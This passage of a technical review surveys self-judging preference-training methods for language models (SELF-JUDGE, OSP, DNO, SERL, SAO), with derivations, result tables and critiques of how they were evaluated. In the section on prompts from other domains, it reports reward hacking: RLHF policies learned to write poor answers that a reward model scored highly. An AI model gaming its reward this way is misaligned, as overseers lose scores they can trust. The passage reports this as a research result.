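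Singh and colleagues use a Swiss-system tournament, a format common in chess, which eliminates no answers and mostly pairs those with similar scores. A tournament of 16 answers might use 32 comparisons, most of them between answers that are hard to separate. Across programming and maths problems, this improved accuracy by up to 10% compared with having the model score each answer alone.

Comparing answers isn't always better than scoring them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a strong grader scoring each proof separately chose better proofs than a knockout tournament or a full set of pairwise comparisons.

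### Outside labels and untested risks

SELF-JUDGE removes the separate reward model but still needs the preference labels that would have trained it. The labels came from people for HH-Helpful and from GPT-4 for UltraFeedback, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used without labels from one of these sources. It also needs many more labels than the first self-rewarding model, which learned to judge from 1,630 examples. Like DICE, the self-training stage adds no outside labels and only applies what the model learned from the existing labels to new answers.

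The evaluation has a similar weakness, since GPT-4 scored every benchmark and no human raters checked the results. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, so the scores there may partly reflect its own preferences.

Lee and colleagues didn't test safety. They left out the harmlessness half of the Anthropic dialogues because its goals conflict with helpfulness, and they warn that models trained this way may give inappropriate answers without added safeguards.

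## Online Self-Preferring models: learning how strongly one answer is preferred

SELF-JUDGE's hard labels are the same for a narrow win and an overwhelming one. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained on the judge's probability instead. They wanted to capture *preference strength*, which they define as the share of people who would prefer one answer to the other. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a model that learns to treat A as the certain winner overestimates the preference strength.

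Like SELF-JUDGE, Online Self-Preferring (OSP) models train on fresh answers with a frozen judge, but they pair the answers differently and use the judge's verdict differently in the loss.

### One training step

OSP starts from an SFT model. Small models can't follow judging instructions well, so Zhai and colleagues first fine-tune them on judging questions made from human preference pairs. A model that already judges well can skip this. A frozen copy of the starting model is both the judge and the reference model. Each step then works as follows:

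1. The policy writes $K$ answers to a prompt. In most runs $K$ was 7.
2. The frozen copy compares each answer with a blank one and gives the probability that the answer is better.
3. These probabilities rank the answers. The best is paired with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.
4. The frozen copy compares the two answers in each pair directly, in both orders. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" give a soft label $p$.
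5. The policy takes a gradient step on the *soft-preference cross-entropy* loss.

Suppose $K = 4$ and the answers beat the blank with probabilities 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.80. Ranked pairing then matches 0.97 with 0.80 and 0.95 with 0.92. The first pair is probably lopsided and the second close. The purpose of pairing this way is to train the policy on a wide range of preference strengths.

Ranked pairing is also meant to save comparisons, but with four answers it takes six (four with the blank and two between answers), the same number as comparing all pairs. With $K = 7$ it takes 10 instead of 21, and with $K = 21$ it takes 31 instead of 210. These figures count each comparison once, and swapping the order adds more. OSP still needs much more computation than offline DPO, which generates and judges nothing during training.

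### What the soft loss does to a pair

Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios, as in DPO, and let $\hat p = \sigma(\beta h)$ be the policy's own prediction that the first answer wins. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPCE}} = -p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

With $p = 1$ this is the DPO loss. In general, it is the average DPO loss when the first answer wins with probability $p$ and the second wins otherwise.

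The size of the soft loss's gradient on a pair is proportional to the difference between $\hat p$ and $p$. Suppose the judge's label is 0.7 and the policy already predicts 0.9. DPO keeps increasing the margin $h$, with weight $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The soft loss reduces it, with weight $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$, until the prediction is back at 0.7. IPO would also reduce the margin here, but its target is the same for every pair. With the same $\beta$, that target, $h = 1/(2\beta)$, corresponds to a prediction of $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, whether the judge's label is 0.55 or 0.99.

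The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how soon the soft loss stops widening a gap. The table gives the value of $h$ at which the prediction matches the label.

| Judge's label | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 10 | 201 |
| 0.70 | 8.5 | 42 | 847 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 110 | 2,197 |

In their main experiments, Zhai and colleagues used 0.02 for TL;DR and 0.001 for the Anthropic helpfulness dialogues (HH). An answer's log-probability is often around −100, so a gap of 847 is practically out of reach. On HH, the policy's predictions must therefore have stayed close to one half, since even $h = 50$ gives only 0.512. (This assumes that $\beta$ multiplies both log-ratios, as the derivation requires. The printed formula applies it only to the first, presumably by mistake.)

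If so, the loss almost never narrowed a gap on HH. It pushed each pair apart with a weight of about $p - 0.5$, which is 0.05 for a label of 0.55 and 0.4 for a label of 0.9. DPO would give both pairs a weight of about 0.5. The loss therefore differs from DPO by giving more weight to pairs with more confident labels, not by having the moving stopping point that Zhai and colleagues emphasise.

### The derivation and the number that replaces its target

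The theory behind OSP starts from the same objective as IPO. The policy should be as likely as possible to beat answers from some comparison policy $\mu$, with the usual KL penalty. Write $w(y)$ for the probability that answer $y$ beats a random answer from $\mu$. The formula for the best policy from the derivation of DPO applies here too, with $w$ as the reward, and gives

$$\beta h = w(y_1) - w(y_2)$$

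Applying $\sigma$ to both sides turns the left into the policy's prediction $\hat p$ and the right into the target, $\sigma\big(w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big)$.

Both $w$'s are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the target lies between $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The target is only 0.73 even if one answer always beats $\mu$ and the other never does.

Estimating $w$ would take many comparisons with answers from $\mu$, so OSP instead uses the judge's probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and it differs from the target in the derivation. Suppose answer A beats answers from $\mu$ 90% of the time and answer B beats them 40% of the time. The derivation's target is $\sigma(0.9 - 0.4) = \sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. But if the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\mu$'s answers are all equally good, A beats B 93% of the time.

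With the judge's probability as the target, $\beta h$ should equal the log-odds of that probability. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are the difference between the two answers' hidden scores, and the best policy is the one that RLHF would reach with those scores as rewards.

If the judge's preferences are circular, no policy can match them, because $h$ is the difference between two numbers, one for each answer, and such differences always add up to zero around a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, the closest the policy can get is to predict 0.5 for all three pairs. Zhai and colleagues suggest that using the judge's probability could capture circular preferences, but only the judge can represent them.

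The substitution matters less when the two answers are close in quality. If they are also close in quality to $\mu$'s answers, the log-odds in the same simple model are about four times the difference in $w$, so using them has nearly the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by four. But when one answer is strongly preferred, the log-odds can grow without limit, and OSP loses the protection that IPO gets from a bounded objective. The derivation therefore motivates a soft label but doesn't justify this particular one, so support for OSP has to come from its experiments.

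Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, had already derived the same target and loss, and they dealt with the bound explicitly. Multiplying $w$ and $\beta$ by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged but widens the range of the targets. Their practical version uses hard labels instead of soft ones. It estimates each answer's win rate by comparing it with the other sampled answers, and trains only on pairs with a large gap in win rate.

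The size of that gap may not matter much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reimplemented the method and raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Changing the required gap moved the win rate by at most 2.4 points, and changing the number of sampled answers moved it by at most 2.1.

### Ranking answers against a blank

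Lee and colleagues had tried using the probability that an answer beats a blank one as the reward for SELF-JUDGE, but found it useless because the probability was always close to 1. Such probabilities can still be used to rank answers. If two answers beat the blank with probabilities of 0.990 and 0.995, PPO receives almost the same reward for both, but the second still ranks higher. On the log-odds scale they differ by 0.7, which isn't tiny.

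Zhai and colleagues didn't measure how well the ranking agreed with people, so it's unclear whether such differences reflect quality or just noise. Ranking mistakes do little harm, though, because the ranking only decides which answers to pair, and at worst the pairing becomes random. The label comes from the direct comparison, so if the lower-ranked answer wins, its label is above one half and the loss pushes the model towards it.

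Direct comparison can also reveal differences that separate scores miss. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score the answers in 7,000 pairs separately and then compare them directly. The separate scores tied on about 60% of pairs. On tied pairs where the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

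### Does the judge's probability measure preference strength?

Lee and colleagues chose hard labels because they didn't think a language model's probability for a letter could count as confidence without calibration. Later measurements mostly support this view. Landesberg found that a judge's token probabilities for 490 pairs were mostly close to 0 or 1. In the pairs where the probability for answer A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability as a number more than halved the average error.

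Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested judges of a similar size to OSP's largest model. They compared the judges' letter probabilities with repeated votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took on a different persona for each vote. The probabilities were off by an average of 13 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and 21 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Training the models to predict the votes reduced these errors to 9 and 10 points.

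OSP's small judges may have been better calibrated than these, because fine-tuning on human choices with a cross-entropy loss rewards accurate probabilities. But this applies at best to answers like those in the dataset, and Zhai and colleagues didn't check calibration on the policy's own answers. Averaging over both orders of the answers can also understate a clear preference.

A newer judge, gpt-6-luna, was much better at giving probabilities that track how divided people are, which is what OSP needs. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) compared its probabilities with the choices of two people on 204 pairs. The two people agreed with each other on 55% of the pairs where the judge was least certain, and on 82% of those where it was most certain.

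### Results on HH and TL;DR

The main experiments used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages and standard deviations over four runs. The last two rows come from runs that used only 2% of each dataset.

| Method | HH score | TL;DR score | TL;DR ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.919 ± 0.001 | 1.93 ± 0.01 | 0.271 ± 0.004 |
| DPO | 0.896 ± 0.041 | 2.24 ± 0.09 | 0.273 ± 0.007 |
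| IPO | 0.925 ± 0.004 | 2.44 ± 0.03 | 0.290 ± 0.012 |
| RLHF | 0.932 ± 0.007 | 2.78 ± 0.11 | 0.210 ± 0.003 |
| OSP | 0.958 ± 0.006 | 2.97 ± 0.06 | 0.275 ± 0.007 |
| RLHF, 2% of data | 0.924 ± 0.005 | 1.82 ± 0.50 | 0.209 ± 0.029 |
| OSP, 2% of data | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 3.01 ± 0.19 | 0.257 ± 0.012 |

The HH scores come from SteamSHP, a judge model trained partly on the same human preferences. SteamSHP scores an answer by the probability that it beats an empty one, so the HH scores cluster near 1. Hugging Face's *SteamSHP-Large* describes this method for a smaller version of the model, and ATYUN's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl* describes it for the version used here. OSP leads RLHF by about 0.5 in log-odds, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that a typical OSP answer beats a typical RLHF answer about 62% of the time.

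The TL;DR scores come from a reward model based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. OSP again has the highest score, and its lead over RLHF is about three times the standard error. ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary from the dataset. IPO has the highest ROUGE score, which is unsurprising because it trains on the dataset's own answers.

GPT-4 preferred OSP's summaries to IPO's in 74 of 100 comparisons. The 100 dialogue comparisons used 50 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. If the summaries were tested the same way, the standard error is about six points, so OSP's lead is clear but its size is uncertain.

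The published examples are less helpful. A user asks whether uuz, a Mongolian dish, is slow-cooked mutton, and the DPO, IPO and RLHF models all appear to reply with advice on growing patchouli. Three separately trained models are unlikely to make the same mistake, and GPT-4's comments describe their replies as confirming the dish. Zhai and colleagues probably printed replies to a different prompt, so the win rates may be unaffected. OSP's reply agrees with the user and describes the dish in detail, and GPT-4 prefers it every time. But uuz is presumably buuz, a steamed dumpling, which would make OSP's confident reply wrong.

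OSP's answers also got longer during training, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to the judge's preference for long answers. None of the scores correct for length, and no human raters checked them. The size of OSP's lead could therefore partly reflect a preference for long answers shared by its judge and the models that scored it.

### What the comparison with DPO, IPO and RLHF can show

The DPO and IPO baselines used stored answers with human labels, so they differ from OSP in both the answers and the judge. The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, also differs. Zhai and colleagues took DPO's $\beta$ from the original DPO paper (0.1 for HH and 0.5 for TL;DR), while OSP's was 100 times smaller for HH and 25 times smaller for TL;DR. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. DPO might also have done better with different settings.

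RLHF is a closer comparison to OSP because both train on newly generated answers. Zhai and colleagues measured how often RLHF's reward model and OSP's judge each agreed with human preferences after training on different shares of the data.

| Share of preference data | HH: judge / reward model | TL;DR: judge / reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% / 41% | 52% / 44% |
| 2% | 57% / 53% | 62% / 57% |
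| 10% | 61% / 56% | 67% / 60% |
| 50% | 66% / 62% | 71% / 65% |
| 100% | 70% / 62% | 71% / 70% |

With all the data, the judge was eight points more accurate than RLHF's reward model on HH, which may explain OSP's lead over RLHF there. On TL;DR the two were almost equally accurate, yet OSP still scored higher, so something else must have helped, perhaps the soft labels or avoiding PPO. The PPO baseline was also weak in Lee and colleagues' work on SELF-JUDGE.

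### Training with 2% of the data

Two per cent of the data is 1,525 examples for HH and 1,850 for TL;DR. With this little data, RLHF's summaries scored slightly worse than those of the SFT model trained on the full dataset, and its results varied widely between runs. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which they say was only 53% accurate on TL;DR. Their table gives 57% for TL;DR and 53% for HH, so they probably quoted the wrong column in the text, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

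OSP scored about the same with 2% of the data as with all of it. This is surprising because its judge became much less accurate, and a weaker judge made the policy much worse in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The average push on HH fell from 0.40 of what perfect labels would give to 0.14, by the $2p-1$ calculation used for the OAIF judges, with $p$ now the judge's accuracy.

One possible explanation is that the judge's task during training was easier than the test. The judge compared the best and worst of several answers, while the dataset contains many close pairs. Another is that the judge and the scoring models shared a simple preference, such as one for length, which takes few examples to learn. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. On HH, Zhai and colleagues also raised $\beta$ to 0.02 and $K$ to 9 for the 2% run, because the judge was worse at telling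 answers apart.

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) also got good results with few labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset. The model then labelled its own new answers with the implicit reward, much as in DICE. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 7.6% to 15.4%, and the method did better than training on the whole dataset's labels. They mostly used hard labels, and softened them only for the pairs where the model's confidence was lowest.

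### Prompts from other domains

To test how well the judges generalise, Zhai and colleagues trained them on HH and then trained policies on questions from two online forums, one about baking and one about academia. SteamSHP, which had been trained on preferences from forums like these, scored the answers.

RLHF with the full-data reward model led to serious *reward hacking*, in which the policy learned to write poor answers that the reward model scored highly. OSP didn't show this problem. For both methods, policies did better when the judge or reward model had been trained on 2% of HH than on the full dataset. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the weaker reward model caused less hacking because it couldn't steer the policy effectively.

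They see this as evidence that modelling preferences instead of rewards can prevent reward hacking. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the OSP and RLHF runs also used different optimisation algorithms. And if OSP's judge follows Bradley-Terry, the two methods have the same kind of ideal policy. A judge that keeps its language-model head may simply generalise better to new topics than a reward model that outputs a single score.

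### Which parts of the method matter

Zhai and colleagues tested the parts of OSP one at a time, using TinyLlama and 2% of HH.

- **Loss.** The soft loss gave the best scores, followed by IPO. The DPO loss helped briefly, but the answers got worse as training continued.
- **Pairing.** Ranked pairing was better and more stable than random pairing, which also worked. Fine-tuning only on the best answer did worse. Always treating the dataset's answer as the winner didn't work, because the SFT model already wrote better answers than the dataset contained.
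- **Sampling.** Answers from the current policy were more useful than answers from the SFT model. Choosing among the SFT model's answers by rejection sampling, as RSO does, was ineffective.

The sampling test is the cleanest evidence here for online training, because it kept the judge and the loss the same. It also included an offline version in which the model itself judged stored answers and gave them soft labels. Self-judging is rarely tested on fixed answers. Zhai and colleagues say that fresh answers allow better exploration than stored answers or samples from the SFT model.

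The failure of DPO is harder to reconcile with OAIF and SELF-JUDGE, where online DPO worked very well. The difference may be due to a less accurate judge, which agreed with people on only 57% of HH pairs, compared with about 68% for SELF-JUDGE's. A weak judge probably gives many labels close to one half, and rounding them to 0 or 1 treats these very slight preferences as certain.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also found that when a policy used its own implicit reward to label fresh answers, DPO with hard labels made the policy worse, while a loss that gave less weight to uncertain pairs improved it.

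### The same loss in another experiment

The same paper also gives the strongest evidence against OSP's loss. It tested an identical formula, called conservative DPO (cDPO), on stored answers with soft labels from PaLM 2-L, and compared it with DPO and the paper's own loss, GDPO. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, and the table gives its win rates against PaLM 2-L's answers, as judged by PaLM 2-L.

| Task | DPO | cDPO (OSP's loss) | GDPO |
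|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday planning | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday planning, no labels of 0.8 or above | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

OSP's loss did no better than DPO on most tasks, and it did much worse when most labels expressed a mild preference, which is where soft labels should help most. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good answers. cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which answer the judge would prefer. But a policy that matches a 60% preference leaves a lot of probability on the worse answer, and if that answer was already common, it may remain the most likely one.

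GDPO multiplies the gap by the strength of the preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(2p-1)h\big)$$

GDPO gives uncertain pairs less weight, but it never narrows a gap that favours the preferred answer. For a pair with a label of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.9, it still widens the gap, with a weight of about 0.12.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. GDPO and OSP's loss both give a pair a weight of $p - 0.5$ when $h$ is 0. With $\beta = 0.001$, the two weights stay nearly equal throughout training, so OSP's main HH run was close to GDPO. With a larger $\beta$, the soft loss starts narrowing gaps much earlier, which seems to have hurt cDPO. This explanation is less certain for OSP's other runs. With a label of 0.55, the loss stops widening the gap at $h = 10$ in TinyLlama's TL;DR runs and its 2% HH run ($\beta = 0.02$), and at $h = 2$ in the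 Mistral run described below ($\beta = 0.1$). Those runs also used fresh answers, which may make the mismatch less harmful.

IPO can also use soft labels. The target for $h$ then becomes $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ instead of $1/(2\beta)$, so a label of 0.7 gives a target of 40% of the usual margin. In the same experiments, this version was sometimes better than ordinary IPO and sometimes worse.

### Mistral 7B without preference training for the judge

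The largest model in the OSP experiments was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which agreed with 67% of human preferences on TL;DR without any training as a judge. Zhai and colleagues therefore let it judge its own summaries straight away. After OSP training on 200 prompts with 21 answers each, the model wrote summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those of the starting model 95% of the time.

The 200 prompts yield 4,200 answers and 2,000 pairs, which is more data than the number of prompts might lead readers to expect. The run also used some human preferences. Before OSP began, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on the human-preferred summaries for 20% of the TL;DR prompts. The 95% win rate is against this fine-tuned model, not the original Mistral.

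That starting point may have been easy to beat. One of its summaries, of a post about loose skin after losing 130 pounds, begins "lost my skin gets tighter, more weight, not tummy tuck". The OSP model's summary of the same post is clear and accurate. An instruction-tuned Mistral can normally write a coherent summary, so part of the gain may have come from recovering an ability that the fine-tuning had damaged. A comparison with the original Mistral would have shown whether it did.

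OSP also beat an online version of the self-rewarding method that used the same judging prompt, and its advantage grew with the number of answers per prompt. But the self-rewarding version trained on only one pair per prompt, the best and worst answers, while OSP gets ten pairs from 21 answers. Some of OSP's efficiency therefore comes from using more of the answers it generates, which hard labels would also allow.

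## SERL and self-synthetic training: self-judging without outside labels, online and offline

Zhai and colleagues' Mistral run used almost no outside preferences, but it began with fine-tuning on summaries that people had preferred. Two systems from late 2025 add no outside preference labels. SERL (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning) trains online, while SAO (Self-Alignment Optimization) trains offline on a fixed dataset that the model wrote and labelled itself. Both start from finished chat models, so some of their skill at judging presumably comes from labels that those models' developers used earlier.

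### How SERL turns comparisons into rewards

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, train one model to answer and to judge at the same time. (The work comes from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026.) Each step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes four answers to a prompt.
2. The same model compares every pair four times, twice in each order. Six pairs make 24 judgements.
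3. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won.
4. Each judgement's reward depends on whether it agrees with the ranking that these shares produce.
5. One update trains the model on both the answers and the judgements.

Ou and colleagues call the win count Copeland-style, after a 1951 voting rule. Copeland's rule awards each pair to the majority winner, whereas SERL counts every verdict, so winning a pair 4–0 earns more than winning it 3–1.

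Suppose, for simplicity, that each pair gets one verdict. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A fourth answer, D, loses to A and B but beats C. A and B each win two of their three comparisons, and C and D each win one. Ranking the answers by wins therefore puts A and B tied for first and C and D tied for last, even though the verdicts on A, B and C form a cycle.

A judgement earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie:

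| Verdict | Wins of the two answers | Reward | Reward after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats D | 2 and 1 | +1 | +0.89 |
| B beats C | 2 and 1 | +1 | +0.89 |
| B beats D | 2 and 1 | +1 | +0.89 |
| A beats B | 2 and 2 | 0 | −0.45 |
| D beats C | 1 and 1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| C beats A | 1 and 2 | −1 | −1.79 |

The last column comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that needs no value function. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of text with a positive result and lowers the probability of the rest. Answers A and B get +1 each, and C and D get −1 each. The model becomes less likely to judge that C beats A, even if C really was better, and less likely to repeat the two verdicts between tied answers, although nothing marks them as wrong.

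If D had lost to the other three answers, A, B and C would have tied, and every verdict in the circle would have earned 0. SERL would discourage all three verdicts without indicating which one to change.

Comparing each pair in both orders limits the damage from position bias. If the model always chose the first answer, every pair would split 2–2 and all four answers would earn the same reward. Training would stall rather than push the policy in the wrong direction.

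SERL also corrects for length. It counts a win only if the two answers' lengths are within about 20% of each other, and multiplies the win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A winning answer that is 10% longer than the loser therefore gets 0.91 of a win. SERL has no KL penalty, so it needs no reference model.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

For general questions, Ou and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, without its answers or labels. They tested every method on AlpacaEval 2.0.

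| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.37% | 55.07% | 3,100 |
| Self-Rewarding | 51.29% | 53.69% | 3,074 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.73% | 55.93% | 3,081 |
| Online DPO, self-judged | 54.07% | 59.74% | 3,429 |
| SERL | 59.90% | 69.88% | 3,017 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 62.16% | 66.47% | 3,034 |

The length-controlled win rate improved quickly, reaching 54.0% after eight steps and 58.2% after 48. Answers got slightly shorter overall, so longer answers can't explain the improvement.

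Separate SERL runs trained models to write news summaries and short stories. GPT-4o compared their outputs with the starting model's on 300 test prompts per task, judging each pair in both orders. SERL's summaries won 120 comparisons, tied 137 and lost 43. Its stories won 78, tied 213 and lost nine, though they were also 21% longer. With a tie counted as half a win, SERL scored 52.7% on summaries and 46.7% on stories against Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger.

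The comparison with Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding isn't quite fair. To avoid outside labels, Ou and colleagues left out the initial fine-tuning on judging examples, and Yuan and colleagues' model had produced few usable pairs without it. But the reported results use each method's best round, which helps Meta-Rewarding, whose length-controlled win rate fell from 54.7% to 52.5% over four rounds.

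Self-judged online DPO is a closer match to SERL because it also trains on fresh answers that the current policy compares in pairs. Its stories were as good as SERL's (28 wins, 241 ties and 31 losses), but SERL did better on AlpacaEval and on summaries (86 wins and 55 losses). Several differences could explain SERL's lead, since online DPO used only two answers per prompt, had no length control and did not train the model as a judge.

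### Removing one reward at a time

Ou and colleagues also trained versions of SERL, each with one part removed. The last two columns give each version's win rate against full SERL, counting a tie as half a win.

| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.37% | 55.07% | 37.2% | 38.5% |
| No reward for answers | 51.47% | 54.95% | 32.3% | 39.8% |
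| No reward for judgements | 54.50% | 65.47% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| No swapping of positions | 54.01% | 63.33% | 42.5% | 48.7% |
| Full SERL | 59.90% | 69.88% | 50% | 50% |

Training both the answers and the judgements improved the answers more than training the answers alone, while training only the judgements didn't improve them. The judgement reward accounts for about 70% of the length-controlled gain on AlpacaEval but only 30% of the raw gain. The judge learned to favour the second answer when the order of the answers wasn't swapped, and summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 without length control.

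### Does consistency make a judge more accurate?

Ou and colleagues say the likely reason the judgement reward helps is that it makes the feedback more accurate. Their direct evidence is that the average judgement reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training. If we ignore ties, a judge that agrees with the ranking with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $2p-1$, so agreement rose from about 73% to 80%.

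But that ranking comes from the model's own verdicts, including the one being checked. With four answers and four judgements per pair, a judge that chose at random would still earn an average reward of about 0.29, ignoring the length correction. A judge that always chose the answer with more bullet points would earn the maximum of 1, provided that no two answers had the same number. The reward therefore measures how consistent the judge's verdicts are. Ou and colleagues didn't compare those verdicts with anyone else's.

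Training for stability can still improve accuracy if most errors are random. Suppose each verdict is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent. The majority of five verdicts is then right 84% of the time, so training the judge to match the majority with a single verdict should make it more accurate. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on judges instead of policies, using stored answer pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels. The judge gives eight verdicts on each pair. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's labels from earlier in training, and the answer favoured by the sum becomes the training label. Verdicts that match this label earn a reward, with a small bonus for explanations that resemble the others.

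Rewarding consistency raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy as a judge from 70.9% to 73.5% on five benchmarks with outside labels. Training on the human labels gave 72.5%. Agreement between the self-generated labels and the human ones rose from 80% to 91.5%.

Self-training doesn't always make a judge more accurate. A simple majority vote over current verdicts averaged 71.7%, but accuracy on one benchmark fell from 78.8% to 74.2%. When Liang and colleagues removed the earlier labels from their own method, the average was 70.4%, slightly below the untrained judge. SERL doesn't keep earlier labels either, although it does pool verdicts across several answers. Liang and colleagues also used human labels to choose their training data, dropping pairs that the judge got right all eight times.

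A check against an outside judge during training would be more informative. Wu and colleagues did this when training a policy to fix software bugs. Their policy compares its own attempts but gets no reward for consistency. Every ten steps, they compared 200 of its verdicts with those of Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Later in training it fell somewhat, even as the policy kept improving. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), which studies reasoning about images and text, also cautions that a self-consistency reward measures agreement with the current policy, not correctness.

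SERL's ablation doesn't settle the question. The judgement reward improved the policy, but it could have done so by reducing random noise in the answer rewards while leaving the judge's biases unchanged.

### SAO: a dataset that the model writes for itself

SAO generates all its answers and labels before training starts. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) take short descriptions of people from Persona Hub, a collection built from web data, and ask the model what each person might want from it. These descriptions are the only outside data. For a newly hired general counsel at TurpCo Industries, for example, the model wrote a request for a report on the company's legal risks. The model then writes two answers to each prompt and picks the better one based on relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity.

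The judge compares each pair once, without swapping the order. Both answers are samples from the same model, so their order is effectively random and position bias should balance out over many pairs.

Training makes one pass over 60,000 pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-\gamma\Big)$$

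Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. With SAO's settings, $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, the gradient weight falls below one half only when the winner's average exceeds the loser's by more than 0.3.

| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | Six general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 74.28 |
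| with SAO | 69.2% | 66.0% | 54.3% | 74.41 |
| with SimPO on outside data | 72.4% | 65.9% | – | 70.38 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.6% | 20.6% | 68.19 |
| with SAO | 33.3% | 39.0% | 28.1% | 68.20 |
| with SimPO on outside data | 53.7% | 47.5% | – | 67.73 |

SAO nearly matched training on outside data for Gemma but was 20 points behind for Llama. MT-Bench scores rose from 8.41 to 8.66 for Gemma and stayed at 7.84 for Llama. Average scores on the general benchmarks barely changed, though Gemma lost two points on school maths problems.

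Raw win rates rose more than length-controlled ones, which suggests that answers also got longer. A higher win rate also does not guarantee that the facts are right. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, the trained Gemma included Emma Stone among those who made their name there before succeeding in film, but Stone was already a film star when she first appeared on Broadway in 2014. A model that has learned a false claim is unlikely to mark it down when judging its own answers.

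The self-written prompts were important to the method. In smaller runs with 10,000 prompts, evaluated by Qwen2-72B, persona-based prompts gave Gemma a raw win rate of 72%, compared with 56% for prompts from UltraFeedback. Without personas, the win rate was 63% and almost half the prompts were repeats, including hundreds of requests to summarise *Pride and Prejudice*. The choice of loss also mattered, since on the same self-labelled pairs DPO raised the raw win rate from 39% to 50%, while SimPO raised it to 74%.

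### Who wrote the answers and who judged them

Yin and colleagues also varied the judge and the source of the answers separately, which few self-judging experiments do. They always trained Gemma-2-9B-it on 10,000 prompts that Gemma had written.

| Answers from | Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | – | 56.50% | 39.30% |
| Gemma | Llama-3-8B | 58.39% | 34.35% |
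| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 59.32% | 34.41% |
| Llama-3-8B | Gemma | 67.30% | 72.73% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 70.28% | 74.06% |

With Gemma as the judge, using Gemma's answers instead of Llama's raised the length-controlled win rate by three points. Switching the judge from Llama to Gemma, with Gemma's answers in both cases, raised it by 12 points. This shows how much the choice of judge can matter, but it doesn't show the effect of fresh answers, because all four datasets were fixed.

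The results don't establish Yin and colleagues' suggestion that Gemma is a better judge than much stronger models. Labels from GPT-4o-mini gave a higher length-controlled win rate than Gemma's own (71.5% against 70.3%) but a lower raw win rate (68.5% against 74.0%). Labels from GPT-4o did worse on both measures, at 63.4% length-controlled and 52.8% raw. Part of the advantage of Gemma's labels may come from Gemma's stronger preference for longer responses.

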